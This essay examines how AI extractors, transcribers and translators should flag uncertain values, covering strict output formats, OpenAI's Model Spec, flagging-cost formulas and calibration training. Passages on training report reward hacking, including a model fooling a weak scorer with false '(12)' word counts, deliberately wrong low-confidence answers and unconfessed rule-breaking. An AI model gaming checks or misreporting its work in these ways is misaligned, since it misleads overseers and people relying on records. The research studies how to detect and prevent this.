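*BatteryLake (2026)*, a system for collecting data on battery ageing, requires every value to come with a supporting quotation, copied exactly from the source. If there is no such quotation, the extractor returns "source page not stated". Applied to the clinic visit, this rule would block "5 mg", because the transcript has no number to quote.

A program can search for a quotation to check that it exists, but judging whether it supports the value requires interpretation. In *From archive to resource* (2026), a model extracting data from old animal studies found the phrase "Mauritian cynomolgus monkeys" and recorded Mauritius as the supplier. The quotation was real, but it gave the animals' origin, not their supplier. In EviSearch, a second reading confirmed the cited passage for 98.9% of values, yet overall accuracy was 91.7%. Some of the errors may be fields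 it wrongly left empty, but others are probably real numbers from the wrong row or patient group.

A page number is much less useful if nobody has checked it. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in a table of extracted data and asked a model to check it against the sources. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed all 40 cells that the researchers had changed by swapping rows or columns, and cited page numbers as the source of the wrong entries. Those page numbers would have made a reviewer more confident in the table.

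Extractors still struggle to link a value to the exact words it came from. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the best system scored 84.9% for giving a correct value with the right page, but 46.4% for giving a correct value with the right words on that page. The company behind the benchmark also makes that system, so the ranking may exaggerate its lead over other products. When a link points only to a page of a dense form, the reviewer has to work out which of several similar dates the extractor used.

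An empty field has no passage to link to, so the extractor can instead list what it searched, such as "transcript and referral letter; no mention of smoking". A researcher who has a third document then knows it is worth checking.

### Agreement between extractions

Running the extractor again catches unstable answers, but a model that fills a gap with the usual dose may do so every time. A second model is a better check. Hsu and colleagues accepted a page automatically if GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini agreed on its type and every score, and sent the rest to a person. The models agreed on 63.8% of pages, and 97.5% of the scores on those pages were right. The 2.5% that were wrong would enter the patients' records without human review.

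The models tend to agree on the easier pages, so the 97.5% overstates the improvement on the 88% that GPT-5.4-mini achieved alone. On one of the tests, the Mini-Mental State Examination, accuracy was 98.5% on the agreed pages, while the better model scored 97.5% on all pages.

Two models can also make the same mistake. The review article *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that requiring two models to agree cut the rate of invented values from about 2.5% to 0.25%. If the models invented values independently, both would do so for the same field about 0.06% of the time. The reported rate is about four times that, which suggests that some fields make both models more likely to invent a value.

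For blank fields, Kumar's second reading is more promising. The first prompt asks GPT-4o for the value of each field, which pushes it to find one. The second asks it to scan the document and list the values that stand out. If only the first reading returns a dose, the model may have invented it to fill the field. Adding the second reading raised the AUROC modestly, from 0.911 to 0.928. The method can also raise false alarms, because the second reading tends to miss values in small print.

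### What a default dose does to a later study

Suppose 1,000 patients in the registry take amlodipine, 600 at 5 mg and 400 at 10 mg. A researcher wants to know whether the higher dose causes more ankle swelling, a known side effect. In this invented example, swelling affects 5% of patients on the lower dose and 15% on the higher. The dose is unreadable for 100 of these patients, and the extractor writes "5" for all of them.

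| Which doses are unreadable, and what happens to them | Swelling at "5 mg" | Swelling at "10 mg" |
|---|---|---|
| None: the true figures | 30 of 600 (5.0%) | 60 of 400 (15.0%) |
| A random 10%, filled in as 5 mg | 36 of 640 (5.6%) | 54 of 360 (15.0%) |
| Mostly after swelling, filled in as 5 mg | 70 of 700 (10.0%) | 20 of 300 (6.7%) |
| Mostly after swelling, left empty | 30 of 600 (5.0%) | 20 of 300 (6.7%) |

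If the unreadable doses are a random sample, the guesses do little harm. But doses are often unreadable for a reason. In the last two rows, doctors have overwritten the dose by hand when they changed it, often because of swelling. All 100 unreadable doses belong to patients who were on 10 mg, and 40 of them had swelling. The guesses move these patients into the 5 mg group, which makes the higher dose appear safer than the lower one. The example is extreme, but the extractor's error rate is the same 10% or less in both cases, so the researcher can't judge how far to trust the result from the error rate alone.

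Leaving the doses empty doesn't remove the bias. If the researcher drops the 100 patients, the difference in swelling rates between the doses shrinks from 10 percentage points to 1.7. But she can see that 40% of the patients without a dose had swelling, compared with 5.6% of the rest, so the doses are clearly not missing at random. She can also test how much the missing doses could change the comparison. If all 100 patients took 5 mg, the lower dose looks worse, and if all took 10 mg, the higher dose does.

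Statisticians often fill in missing values themselves, using a range of plausible values so that the final result reflects the uncertainty. They can do that only if they know which values are missing. It also helps to know why a value is missing, because a researcher who read "illegible: overwritten by hand" would suspect a change of dose and ask the clinics for the prescriptions.

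## What should a model do when the requested format leaves no room for a flag?

The researcher could see which doses were missing only because the registry let the extractor leave cells empty. Other formats are stricter. An accounts program may require a number in every field, a hospital may ask for "translation only", and a broadcaster may limit subtitles to 42 characters a line. If a total is smudged or a name is muffled, the model can either guess and keep to the format, or flag the doubt and risk breaking it.

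### Clean output or disclosure

Customers have good reasons to want clean output. A program that expects `{"total": 1240.00}` will usually stop with an error if the reply begins "Here is the data, but the total was hard to read." JSON, the format in that example, doesn't allow comments. Of the three invented models in the first section, the best flagged 50 of 1,000 items, and 8 of those 50 items were wrong. If each item were a separate request and every flag broke the format, 50 requests would fail, including 42 where the model's answer was correct.

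The customer may also have a review step already. A translation agency whose editor compares every sentence with the original gains little from a note that a sentence needs checking. Too many notes can do harm, because people learn to skip them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, gives a similar reason for limiting how often a model asks permission: users who have to confirm trivial actions may get used to confirming everything.

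On the other hand, readers take a guess in a record as an assertion. The accounts department can't tell a total the model read from one it made up. The person relying on the record often didn't choose the format. For example, a patient who signs a translated consent form never asked for "translation only". The model also can't rely on a review step. OpenAI points out that a model working inside another company's software can't determine whether there is an end user or what that person sees.

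Most arguments for clean output are about where to put a doubt, not whether to record it. For example, a program that crashes on an extra sentence may accept an extra field. The only argument for omitting a doubt entirely is the worry about too many caveats, which applies much more to small doubts than to an unreadable total.

### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI ranks the rules in the Model Spec. Nobody can override a "root" rule. A customer can override a "user" rule, but only explicitly, while context alone can override a "guideline". Five passages in the October 2025 version bear on a doubtful "translation only" job:

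| Passage | Rank | What it asks of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Follow all applicable instructions | Root | Be explicit if an instruction can't be fulfilled |
| Do not lie | User | Don't mislead anyone, including by deliberately withholding important information |
| Avoid overstepping | User | When a program will use the output, "just follow transformation instructions without comment" |
| Interactive and programmatic use | Guideline | For a program, keep to the exact format and don't ask clarifying questions |
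| Express uncertainty | Guideline | Mention a doubt that would, or should, change what the user does |

"Translation only" clearly overrides the last of these. It is less clear whether it overrides the rule against lying, which protects third parties as well as the customer. People usually write "translation only" to get rid of "Sure, here's your translation!", and few mean for the model to hide a serious problem, although one could argue that a customer who explicitly rules out comments has accepted the risk. OpenAI tells models to follow the intent of an instruction as well as its wording, which favours disclosing a doubt that matters.

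The examples in the document don't settle the question. In one, a developer asks the model to add type labels to a short program and return only the code. The program has a bug, and OpenAI wants the model to leave it in without comment. In a chat, the model should leave the bug in but point it out. The code-only case supports silence about a fault in the customer's own text, which the customer can still inspect, but it doesn't cover a fault that the model may be adding.

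In a contrasting example, a developer asks the model to translate a program from one language to another and to reply with only valid code. The approved answer opens with a code comment stating which environment the program is meant to run in. This discloses an assumption without breaking the format, because comments are valid code.

A third example shows a blurry photo of a pill bottle. In a chat, the model should say that it can't read the label and ask for the name, and guessing ibuprofen counts as a violation. If the same photo arrived through a program that requested only a drug name, the guideline on programmatic use would rule out asking. When no answer in the requested format would comply with a higher-ranking rule, OpenAI says the model should use the format's own way of refusing if there is one, and otherwise break the format. OpenAI's example, though, is a yes-or-no question about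 a private person's phone number, where the higher rule is privacy. Whether an unreadable total also justifies refusing or breaking the format depends on how one reads the rule against lying.

OpenAI has revised the document several times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, while staying faithful to what people intend. Two of the new version's five core values matter here, as described in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and care includes attending to the people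 affected and doing work they can rely on. The people affected include a patient who signs a translated form.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new spec and the old one "philosophically and practically similar". His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A "translation only" order is a hard case when the model has a serious doubt, because two reasonable rules, following the requested format and flagging doubt, conflict.

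OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 version of its Model Spec that its released models don't yet fully reflect the rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) present tests that measure how well models follow them. A developer whose product depends on a strict format should likewise test how the model handles a serious doubt, instead of assuming that it will follow the published guidance.

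### How a strict format can force a guess

OpenAI ranks the possible responses to a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A field that accepts only a number and can't be empty rules out the middle three, so the model can give only a confident right answer or a confident wrong one.

Some software enforces this mechanically. As the model writes, the software sets the probability of anything that would break the format to zero. It then scales up the rest so that they add to one again. Suppose a model reading a stained invoice gives these probabilities for the total (real systems work on smaller pieces of text, but the effect is the same):

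| Possible output | Before | After the software rules out an empty value |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 60% | 0% |
| 1,240.00 | 25% | 62.5% |
| 1,740.00 | 15% | 37.5% |

The model's most probable output was an empty value, which was correct, but the format replaced it with a number. If the software calculates a confidence score after this step, the guess gets 62.5% (0.25/0.40) instead of 25%. If there were only one candidate number, its score would be 100%, however unlikely it was originally. A developer who uses scores to choose which fields to check should therefore use the scores from before the scaling.

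Allowing an empty value removes the pressure to guess, but a model may guess anyway. Models did so with blank HIV fields on maternity forms (Pather et al.) and with unanswerable questions about recordings (Nesterenko et al.).

Neither study compared a strict format with a looser one on the same material, so they can't show how much guessing the format causes. A developer could measure this for a particular product by blacking out the totals on 100 invoices and running the model on them twice, once requiring a number and once allowing an empty value. The test should also include invoices with legible totals, to check whether allowing an empty value makes the model leave out totals it could have read.

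### From the least disruptive option to the most

The model should use the first of these options that gets the doubt to someone who can act on it:

| Option | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An existing field or permitted empty value | `"total": null` | A format that allows it |
| 2. A conventional mark inside the text | "(name unclear)" | Space, and readers who know what it means |
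| 3. A message outside the output | A warning in the job report | A separate channel, and someone who reads it |
| 4. A question before starting | "Twice a week, or every two weeks?" | A person available to answer |
| 5. Partial delivery with the gap stated | "199 of 200 invoices; one unreadable" | A customer who can use an incomplete result |

A flag inside the record stays with it, while a message outside the record may reach only the person who ordered the work. It can therefore make sense to use both, with a short mark in the text and the explanation in the job report.

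A model that delivers an incomplete record should clearly separate what it finished from what it didn't. OpenAI gives a similar example of a file too long for the model to return in one message. The model should deliver the first part in full, explain why it has stopped and offer to continue. Stopping in the middle of a line or returning a shortened version with placeholders is a violation.

### The invoice

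A supplier sends the clinic an invoice with a coffee stain over the total. The legible lines add up to $1,240, but the total may also include tax or delivery. If the format allows an empty value, the model should leave the total empty. If there is a notes field, the model can add "total illegible; listed items come to 1,240.00", which gives the bookkeeper the figure without presenting it as the amount due.

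If the field requires a number, the model can't fill it in honestly. Zero is a particularly bad choice, because the accounts program may record that the clinic owes nothing. If the software only checks the format afterwards, the model can leave the field out or write "unreadable" in it. The program will then reject the invoice, which is a good result only if rejected invoices go to a person rather than disappearing or stopping the whole batch. If the software enforces the format as the model writes, the model may not be able to do either, and only the developer can fix the problem.

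### The subtitle

In a recorded public meeting, a speaker names the person she told about a safety fault, but a cough covers part of the name, which could be Marin or Martin. The line "I told Dr (name unclear) on Monday." is 35 characters long, so it fits the broadcaster's 42-character limit.

"I told Dr Marin or Dr Martin on Monday" would fit too, but viewers would think the speaker was unsure, when the doubt was the transcriber's. With a limit of 32 characters, the best line may be "I told a doctor on Monday." That is true, and OpenAI advises models to leave out an uncertain detail that isn't essential. But if the meeting is about who knew of the fault, the name is essential, and the shorter line hides that she gave one. The editor then needs a message outside the subtitles, with the time in the recording.

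It is practical for a model to ask a question when subtitling a recorded programme, but not a live one. Breaking the format is a poor choice in either case, since a faulty subtitle file could leave deaf viewers with no subtitles. For live broadcasts, the uncertainty mark can appear on screen and someone can correct the saved version later.

### The consent form

A clinic asks for a Spanish translation of a consent form for a 12-week drug trial and specifies "translation only". Under the form, patients will have "biweekly blood tests", which can mean twice a week or every two weeks, so a patient would be agreeing to either 24 tests or 6. The usual Spanish phrases, "dos veces por semana" and "cada dos semanas", each have only one of those meanings.

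The clinic knows the answer and nobody has signed anything yet, so asking is easy. In a chat, the model should ask, even though that is one of the more disruptive options. A message sent with the finished translation would also work if the model were sure somebody would read it before printing the form.

If a program sent the request and nobody is available to answer a question, the model should put both readings in the clause in brackets, as "[dos veces por semana / cada dos semanas]". This arguably still obeys "translation only", because both phrases translate what the clinic wrote. It also makes the form unfit to sign, which is an advantage here. Neither staff nor the patient would have reason to question "cada dos semanas" on its own, but staff will probably notice the brackets, and if they don't, a patient who sees two frequencies is likely to ask which is right.

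US rules require a qualified human translator to check a machine translation of a text this important, but the model should still mark the ambiguity. A reviewer who compares "biweekly" with "cada dos semanas" sees an acceptable translation, and may approve it without considering that "biweekly" can also mean twice a week.

### What the developer has to provide

In all three cases the model can do only what the surrounding software permits. It can notice a doubt, choose the least misleading output the format allows, and avoid describing incomplete work as complete, but it can't add a field or make anyone read a warning.

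A developer can remove the conflict by giving the model a function for raising questions. In an example from OpenAI, the developer of a coding assistant forbids ordinary text replies because the program can handle only function calls, which are structured messages that trigger a particular action. One of the functions asks the user a question, so the model can respond to an ambiguous request without breaking the format. A translation program could supply a similar function for reporting a doubt, with the passage, the possible readings and the reason. The translation could then follow as strict a format as the customer likes. Developers can also train a model to write a separate report on its own work.

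Somebody has to read the model's warnings. If they go into a log that nobody opens, the hospital gets a form with no sign that anything was uncertain. The program could instead prevent a consent form from being marked final until someone resolves the uncertain passages, but allow subtitles to go out with some unresolved. The developer should also tell the model how its output will be used, because the threshold for flagging should differ depending on whether an editor will check every line or patients will receive the text directly.

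Some developers will want a best guess every time. That can be reasonable for a rough search index, where a wrong total does little harm. OpenAI lets developers give such instructions, though it warns that using a model's output to mislead others may break its usage policies. A developer who asks for guesses should label the column "estimated", because only the developer knows that later readers will need the label.

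If the developer has provided no other way to flag uncertainty and the format has no room for a mark, the model has to choose between breaking the format and entering a guess that readers can't recognise as one. Someone will usually notice a rejected file and fix it, but a wrong total may go unnoticed until the supplier complains, and a wrong consent form may never be discovered. Breaking the format is therefore justified when a wrong value could do serious harm and the failure would stop only that one item, but not to avoid misspelling a name in a live broadcast.

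## How can a model be trained to flag real errors and leave the rest unmarked?

Room for a flag is of little use if the model's training has taught it to guess, and ordinary training tends to do that.

### Why ordinary training favours a guess

Developers improve language models partly through reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual scoring rewards guessing. A right answer gets one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get zero. Suppose an amlodipine dose is muffled in a recording, and there is a 10% chance that it was 5 mg. Writing "5 mg" scores 0.1 points on average, and writing "inaudible" scores zero. Since a guess never scores lower than "inaudible", training on these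 scores gives the model no incentive to mark the gap.

Public benchmarks also discourage models from flagging uncertainty. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other gave partial credit, but could still score it below a passable answer that contained made-up facts. A company whose model flags uncertainty can therefore fall in the rankings, even if its users are better off.

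Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *s* is the chance that an answer is right, giving it earns *s* − (1 − *s*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is positive only when *s* is greater than *t*. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points for 90%. They think it impractical to base the deduction on real harm, because harm depends on the task and on who uses the answer. That is true of a general benchmark, but a clinic knows its task and who will use the answer, so it could base the deduction on harm.

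### When a flag is worth the check

A flag costs somebody time whether or not the flagged words are wrong. Let *p* be the chance that a span is wrong, *L* the loss if the error goes undetected, *c* the cost of a check and *r* the chance that the check catches a real error. Without a flag, the average loss is *pL*. With one, the reviewer spends *c* and still misses some errors, so the average loss is *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. The flag is worth adding when

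*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/(*rL*).

Suppose the clinic counts everything in minutes of staff time. A check takes 0.20 minutes (12 seconds) and catches 80% of errors, and an ordinary undetected error costs 20 minutes. The threshold is then 0.20/(0.8 × 20), or 1.25%. Keeping *c* and *r* the same, it changes with the loss:

| Span | Loss if wrong and undetected | Flag when the chance of error exceeds |
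|---|---|---|
| Date of the last visit | 20 minutes | 1.25% |
| Drug dose | 500 minutes | 0.05% |
| A filler word such as "well" | 0.1 minutes | 250%, so never |

Any threshold implies that harm to a patient equals some number of minutes. Harm can't really be measured that way, but it is better to choose the number openly.

The rule also shows how much time good discrimination saves. In the first section's example, 10 of 1,000 items were wrong. If each error loses 20 minutes, the model that flagged 200 items, including 6 errors, would save 96 minutes and require 40 minutes of checking. The model that flagged 50 items, including 8 errors, would save 128 minutes and require 10 minutes of checking. Flagging all 1,000 would save 160 minutes but require 200 minutes of checking, which is worse than having no flags. If all the items were drug doses, flagging everything would save 4,000 minutes for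 the same 200 minutes of checking.

Reviewers would catch some share *u* of errors without a flag, so *r* in the formula becomes *r* − *u*. With *u* at 0.3, the threshold for an ordinary detail rises to 2%. *r* may also fall below 0.8 if the page fills with warnings. If it fell to 0.2, the threshold would be 5% even with *u* at 0.

A developer could try to teach the 1.25% threshold directly by deducting 79 points for each unflagged error (*t* = 98.75%). *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this would work. The study trained a small language model on school maths problems, with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a deduction for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so answering everything would break even at a deduction of 2.34 (0.701/0.299). After training, the model declined to answer 1% to 3% of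 new problems when the deduction was a quarter of that, and at least 99% when it was four times that. With the larger deduction, it declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

A deduction of about 9.4 corresponds to a confidence threshold of roughly 90%, so a model that could tell easy problems from hard ones would have kept answering the easy ones. This model instead learned to give the same response to every problem. A larger model or longer training might do better, but a heavy penalty alone doesn't teach a model where its errors are.

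### A reward for accurate confidence

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence, and to score that confidence as well as the answer. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best average score for reporting the true probability. The best-known is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

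Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the ordinary point for a right answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Suppose the dose is partly audible and "5 mg" has an 80% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.55 |
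| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.60 |

If the answer has a chance *s* of being right and the model states a confidence of *q*, the average reward is *s*² − (*q* − *s*)². The second term is zero only when *q* equals *s*, so the reward is highest when the stated confidence is accurate. The first term grows with *s*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

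Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would get a perfect score of 0, while an answer with an accurate 80% would average −0.16. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and show that it can happen selectively when models train on practical datasets. Adding a point for correctness doesn't always prevent it. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier score, an answer with an accurate 80% confidence earns about 0.30 on average, but one with an accurate 30% earns about −0.31. On hard questions, the model would then earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence. The Brier version avoids this as long as the penalty counts no more than the point for being right.

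To test RLCR, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that came with paragraphs to read. Two-thirds of the questions were missing one or both of the relevant paragraphs, roughly like a record with part of its source lost. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Right answers | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error on six other question sets | AUROC on those sets |
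|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Rewarding only right answers improved accuracy but left the model's stated confidence useless for finding errors. RLCR kept nearly all of the accuracy and almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar material. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the changed reward. Prompting the ordinary model to reason about its doubts reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without that reasoning had an error of 0.09.

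The improvement in discrimination is less impressive. The average probability of the words in the ordinary model's answer had a slightly higher AUROC on the same questions (0.72), although it was badly calibrated. On maths problems, a separate classifier was better than basic RLCR at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.78 to 0.67). Training the model briefly on worked examples before applying RLCR closed that gap, but the resulting model was less accurate on other subjects.

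Flagging errors in records also requires distinctions that the Brier score barely rewards. Under the 1.25% rule, an ordinary detail with a 98% chance of being right should get a flag, and one with a 99.9% chance should not. Yet a model that states 99.9% when the true chance is 98% loses only 0.0004 points under RLCR. Tan and colleagues constructed rewards that penalize overconfidence more heavily, and found that models trained on them leaned towards underconfidence. Their strictest formula would suit drug doses better, because it deducts about 0.04 points for the same overstatement, roughly a hundred times as much as RLCR.

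The models also tend to state confidence in round numbers. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models trained with RLCR and similar methods mostly gave high scores with one decimal place, such as 0.9. Scores this coarse can't express a threshold of 98.75%, so software has to convert them into measured error rates using examples with known answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), this kind of conversion cut several models' calibration error from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. But the conversion can't distinguish between two items that both got 0.9.

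The Brier score can also be used without reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of it directly to the probabilities a model gives to each possible confidence score, which makes training simpler.

### Confidence for each sentence

A reviewer would learn very little from one score for a whole clinic note. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained two fairly small models to write a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a long answer. A fact-checking model compared each sentence with web pages. The reward was highest when the score matched the result, and confident errors received the largest penalty.

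They compared the trained models with LUQ, an earlier method that generates several answers and measures how well they agree. The table shows results for the Llama model when it scored fixed texts. Rank correlation measures whether more accurate sentences get higher scores, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no correlation.

| Questions | Calibration error, LUQ | Calibration error, LoVeC | Rank correlation, LUQ | Rank correlation, LoVeC |
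|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training questions | 21.5% | 2.5% | 0.568 | 0.570 |
| Biographies | 29.5% | 4.2% | 0.638 | 0.647 |
| People, cities, films and companies | 23.2% | 6.2% | 0.625 | 0.628 |

LoVeC's scores were much closer to actual accuracy than LUQ's, but they ordered the sentences hardly any better. Another version of the training did slightly better on ordering, with correlations of 0.604 to 0.656. Unlike LUQ, the untrained model was well calibrated but ordered the sentences poorly, with a calibration error of 6.0% and a rank correlation of 0.091 on the first collection.

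LoVeC is fast because it needs one answer instead of several, and in one test it was 20 times as fast as LUQ. Combining the two raised the rank correlation by about five points on average, so a hospital with enough time could reasonably use both. LoVeC also transferred well to short trivia questions. But all of these tests concern general knowledge, and the biographies resemble the training questions more than a clinic note does.

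Sentence scores are also too coarse for a line such as "Amlodipine 5 mg once daily" when only the dose is in doubt. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method that breaks a text into single claims and gives each a confidence score. The drug, dose and frequency would each get a score, so the software could hold back only the dose.

It is better to have software apply the cost rule to these scores than to let the model decide what to flag. *I-CALM* (2026) points to evidence that models may fail to turn their stated confidence into sensible choices about when to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that a model's confidence helps predict when it will abstain. But the model may still abstain at the wrong threshold, and a clinic can change a number in its software much more easily than it can retrain a model.

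### Detectors that read internal states

A model's internal numbers can reveal uncertainty that its stated score doesn't, as they did when a classifier used them to separate speech from silence in Whisper. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a similar detector for written text. It scores each word or part of a word as the model writes, so the software can highlight a doubtful name or number almost at once.

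To get examples of invented details for training the detector, the researchers had several models write long answers full of names, dates and citations, and had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each one. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal states which details the search would fail to support. Often only part of a detail is wrong (in "born in 2002", the error may be only in the last two digits), so training gradually concentrated on the highest-scoring part of each detail.

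On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also made small changes to the model reached 0.90, while a method that measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers reached 0.71. The modified probe did as well on medical questions that were not in the training data (0.91), and reached 0.88 on maths problems, where there were no invented names to find. But on long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones, so a developer who wants to check long notes should train on long text.

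The probes also worked on text from other models, though their scores usually dropped by 0.02 to 0.04. So if a clinic's scribe is a closed commercial product, another company could run the finished note through an open model and read that model's internal states instead.

At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine details, the best probe caught 72% of the invented ones. Applied to the clinic's 1,000 items, those rates would produce about 106 flags, 7 of them on real errors. For ordinary details, checking the flags would take 21 minutes and save about 110, so it is still worthwhile by the cost rule. But Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for high-stakes use. When they used probe scores to decide when a model should decline to answer, reducing inventions meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

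A probe will also learn some of the mistakes in its training labels, which limits its accuracy. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling method caught 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged details.

A more basic problem for records is that the probe is designed to detect things that aren't true in the world. It may flag an invented court case but miss a wrong dose, because "5 mg" is a real dose of a real drug. It also doesn't directly target errors that link real things wrongly, such as attributing the aunt's heart attack to the mother. Obeso and colleagues say they did not aim to catch text that contradicts a supplied source, which is the main kind of hallucination in a record.

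Obeso and colleagues cite earlier probes for document summaries, and *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) covers several detectors for RAGTruth, a collection of AI-written texts based on supplied documents. It cites an earlier finding that uncertainty about the next word reveals the start of an invented passage fairly well, with an AUROC near 0.8, but is close to chance for the rest, probably because the later words follow naturally from a wrong first word. Software could therefore use uncertainty about the first word to trigger a flag and grammar to decide where the flag ends. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) instead tries to detect both the start and the continuation of an invented passage from a different model's internal states.

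### Asking for a confession

Scores and probes are meant to find errors in particular words. They can't show that a model left out the diet advice or chose one meaning of "biweekly" because the form required it, but the model can record this in a separate report on its work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to write such reports.

After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and describes any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgment calls. A separate model then scores the report for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalized during training for reporting that it took a shortcut.

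OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and gave it tests designed to provoke cheating, rule-breaking and making things up. The model broke an instruction and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That appears to be a share of all responses, not of the failures. If the model had failed in 20% of its responses, for example, it would have left more than a fifth of those failures unconfessed.

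OpenAI also tested training with a poor scorer. The model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and a weaker model that counted badly scored both its answers and its confessions. The trained model learned to fool the scorer by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. Yet its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that pointing out a real fault, and verifying it once it has been pointed out, is easier than defending a false account.

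The argument is weaker when the model reports no fault, because checking that claim is as hard as checking the answer. Most of the missed failures came from genuine confusion. A scribe that mistook "quince" for "cinco" would not report the error, because it would not have detected it. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer the report's questions honestly and still omit a problem that nobody thought to ask about. After further training, their model was more likely to identify its bad behaviour as a failure instead of just saying it was unsure. But it did worse on one test, for deliberately poor performance, mostly in borderline cases.

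For records, confessions seem best suited to choices the model made knowingly, such as filling a required field with the usual dose. The clinic would have to ask about those choices specifically, with a question like "Did you enter any value that the source does not state?" Asking "Did you follow the instructions?" could miss them, because the model may have been told to fill in every field.

Such honesty may not last. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), a controlled study, describes the disclosure of failures as unstable under reinforcement learning, though it doesn't establish how common the problem is in deployed systems. A developer who trains a scribe to confess should therefore repeat the tests after every later round of training. Confession training also changes the model that does the main work, which could in theory make it worse at that work. *Split Personality Training*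 (2026) avoids this by putting the reporting behaviour in an add-on that is switched off while the model writes its answer.

### Which methods have been tried on records

Most of the evidence comes from question answering, where answers are easy to score. *Auto-Fill* (2026), which predicts missing values in tables, offers RLCR's reward as an optional training step. Its task is close to data entry, but in a registry an empty cell should usually stay empty. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) studies the confidence that models state in their translations, not how to train them to state it better.

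| Method | Tests on questions and puzzles | Tests on tasks closer to records |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Factual questions, science, maths | Missing table values, as an optional step |
| Scores after each sentence | Long factual answers, trivia | None; translation is a suggestion for future work |
| Internal-state detectors | Long factual and medical answers, trivia, maths | Summaries and other text based on documents |
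| Confessions | Stress tests of cheating, rule-breaking and invention | None in OpenAI's two posts |
| Placeholders for doubtful words | None | Speech transcripts |
| Classifiers trained on extracted fields | None | Business invoices |

Kumar's invoice classifier scores another model's output without changing how that model behaves. *RAS* is the best example of training the model that writes the record itself. It taught the smallest version of Whisper to write a placeholder where it would otherwise have made a mistake.

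The researchers first ran Whisper on recordings with known transcripts, replaced its errors with placeholders and trained it to produce the edited transcripts. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward that added a point for each correct word and deducted one for each wrong word and about half a point for each word covered by a placeholder. They based the half-point deduction on the choices 42 listeners made between transcripts with errors and transcripts with gaps.

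Training raised the average score on clean audiobooks from 0.860 to 0.881, where 1 is perfect. Replacing low-probability words with placeholders, without any training, reached 0.865. On conversations that mixed English and Mandarin, training raised the score from −0.11 to 0.48, while placeholders alone reached −0.07. Much of that gain came from better recognition rather than better judgment about when to leave a gap, since the share of correct words rose from 59% to 74%.

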